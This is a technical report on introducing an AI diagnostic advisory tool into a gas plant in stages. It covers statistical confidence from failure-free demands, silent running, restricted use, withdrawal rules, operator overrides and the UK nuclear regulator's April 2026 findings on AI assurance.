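Even a thorough simulator test leaves some doubt about whether the simulator resembles the plant. A staged introduction lets plant staff check this before operators depend on the tool. It cannot replace the simulator test, because evidence from real upsets builds up very slowly at 10 demands a year.

| Time without wrong advice | Demands | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
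|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 26% |
| 5 years | 50 | 5.8% |
| 10 years | 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 years | 299 | 1.0% |

The plant would have replaced the tool several times before it recorded 299 failure-free demands. Twenty similar plants together could record that many in about 18 months, but only if they all used the same version and their upsets were independent.

In silent running, the tool receives live data and records its advice, but operators do not see it. Engineers compare each diagnosis with the cause that the investigation later finds. This tests the data connections, the timing and the realism of the simulator without exposing the plant to wrong advice, but it does not test how operators would respond to the tool.

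The gas plant could end this stage after at least a year and 10 upsets if all the tool's advice was right and on time. A tool that was wrong in 1% of real upsets would have a 90% chance of meeting this rule, but one that was wrong in 20% would have only an 11% chance. If the tool makes a mistake, the engineers should reproduce the upset on the simulator. If the tool then gets it right, the simulator has a fault and the acceptance test needs repeating.

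Under restricted use, operators now see the advice, but only in less dangerous conditions. The restriction has to depend on information available before the tool makes a diagnosis. A rule that allows advice "only for compressor trips" would fail, because the tool might mistake a gas leak for a compressor trip. The plant could instead show the advice only while no gas detector is sounding.

If that rule excluded every severe upset, the tool could be wrong in up to 1.9% of the rest without exceeding the accident limit, and 153 simulator tests without a failure would be enough to start this stage. But if the detectors behind the rule miss 1 severe upset in 10, and the tool is always wrong in those cases, the tool would cause almost four times as many accidents as the owners allow.

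During restricted use, operators should write down their own diagnosis before they see the tool's. This helps prevent them from copying the tool's errors and shows how often they disagree with it. Restricted use could end after two years if the tool has given no wrong advice, the planted-error test supports the assumed value of 0.3, and the tool has passed the full simulator test for severe upsets. The tool should keep running silently during upsets from which the plant has excluded it.

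Full use, the last stage, needs a rule for returning the tool to an earlier stage. The gas plant could return it to silent running after any wrong advice in a severe upset, or after two wrong answers in a block of 20 upsets. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would trigger the second rule in about 2% of blocks, while one that is wrong 10% of the time would trigger it in 61%. A single wrong answer in an ordinary upset calls for an investigation but not withdrawal, since even a tool at the 1% limit has about a 10% chance of giving one in any year.

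A good record at one stage is evidence for the next only if the demands on the tool are similar. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) assume that mishaps in autonomous vehicles are independent and equally likely on every demand, which could be a single trip. That assumption fails if the supplier updates the tool between stages, or if the next stage adds harder upsets. They point out that machines with limited tasks in protected environments, such as a crane in a factory, are easier to develop and assess, partly because there is less pressure to change them quickly. The gas plant should therefore keep the same version through all the stages.

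Wrong advice in real upsets is too rare to be the only thing the plant monitors. Pan and colleagues suggest also tracking changes in the inputs and cases where the tool declines to answer or people override it. Suppose operators used to reject the tool's advice in 1 upset in 20 and now reject it in 1 in 5. Either the tool has become worse or they have stopped trusting it, and the plant should find out which. The plant should also investigate a fall in rejections, because operators who have stopped checking the advice can raise the accident rate even if the tool hasn't changed.

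### The British regulator's findings of April 2026

ONR worked through these questions with other regulators and four nuclear organisations. The trial covered two uses of AI, the weld inspection described earlier and the characterisation and sorting of radioactive waste. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said approval would depend on the detailed design. Its findings are not a formal regulatory position. Both uses involved models that perform one task and do not learn during operation.

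ONR concluded that monitoring matters even more for AI than for other components, because a model depends strongly on its data. Planned upgrades and unnoticed shifts in the data can both invalidate earlier evidence. A plant that moves a tool to a new application has to validate it again, although general lessons from the first application can speed this up. Those lessons may be less useful if people will rely on the AI more in the new application.

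ONR advised starting with stricter controls in the first years of use where a tool's reliability is very uncertain. As experience grows, the plant may safely reduce or remove controls that prove unnecessarily burdensome. It should design the system from the outset to allow these changes, and early trials must be able to "fail safely".

This advice suits waste sorting better than control rooms. A machine that sorts 300 items a day meets as many demands in one day as the gas plant does in 30 years. In one of the trial's applications, a separate radiation detector also checks the items the AI identifies, so staff would find some errors quickly. At the gas plant, three years without wrong advice would still be consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%.

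The gas plant's owners should therefore not relax a control just because nothing has gone wrong. If they want to stop requiring a second operator to confirm each diagnosis, they should run the planted-error test with and without the second operator. If operators follow wrong advice 20% of the time with confirmation and 30% without, removing the requirement would raise the accident rate by half, and the owners can check whether the tool still meets their limit.
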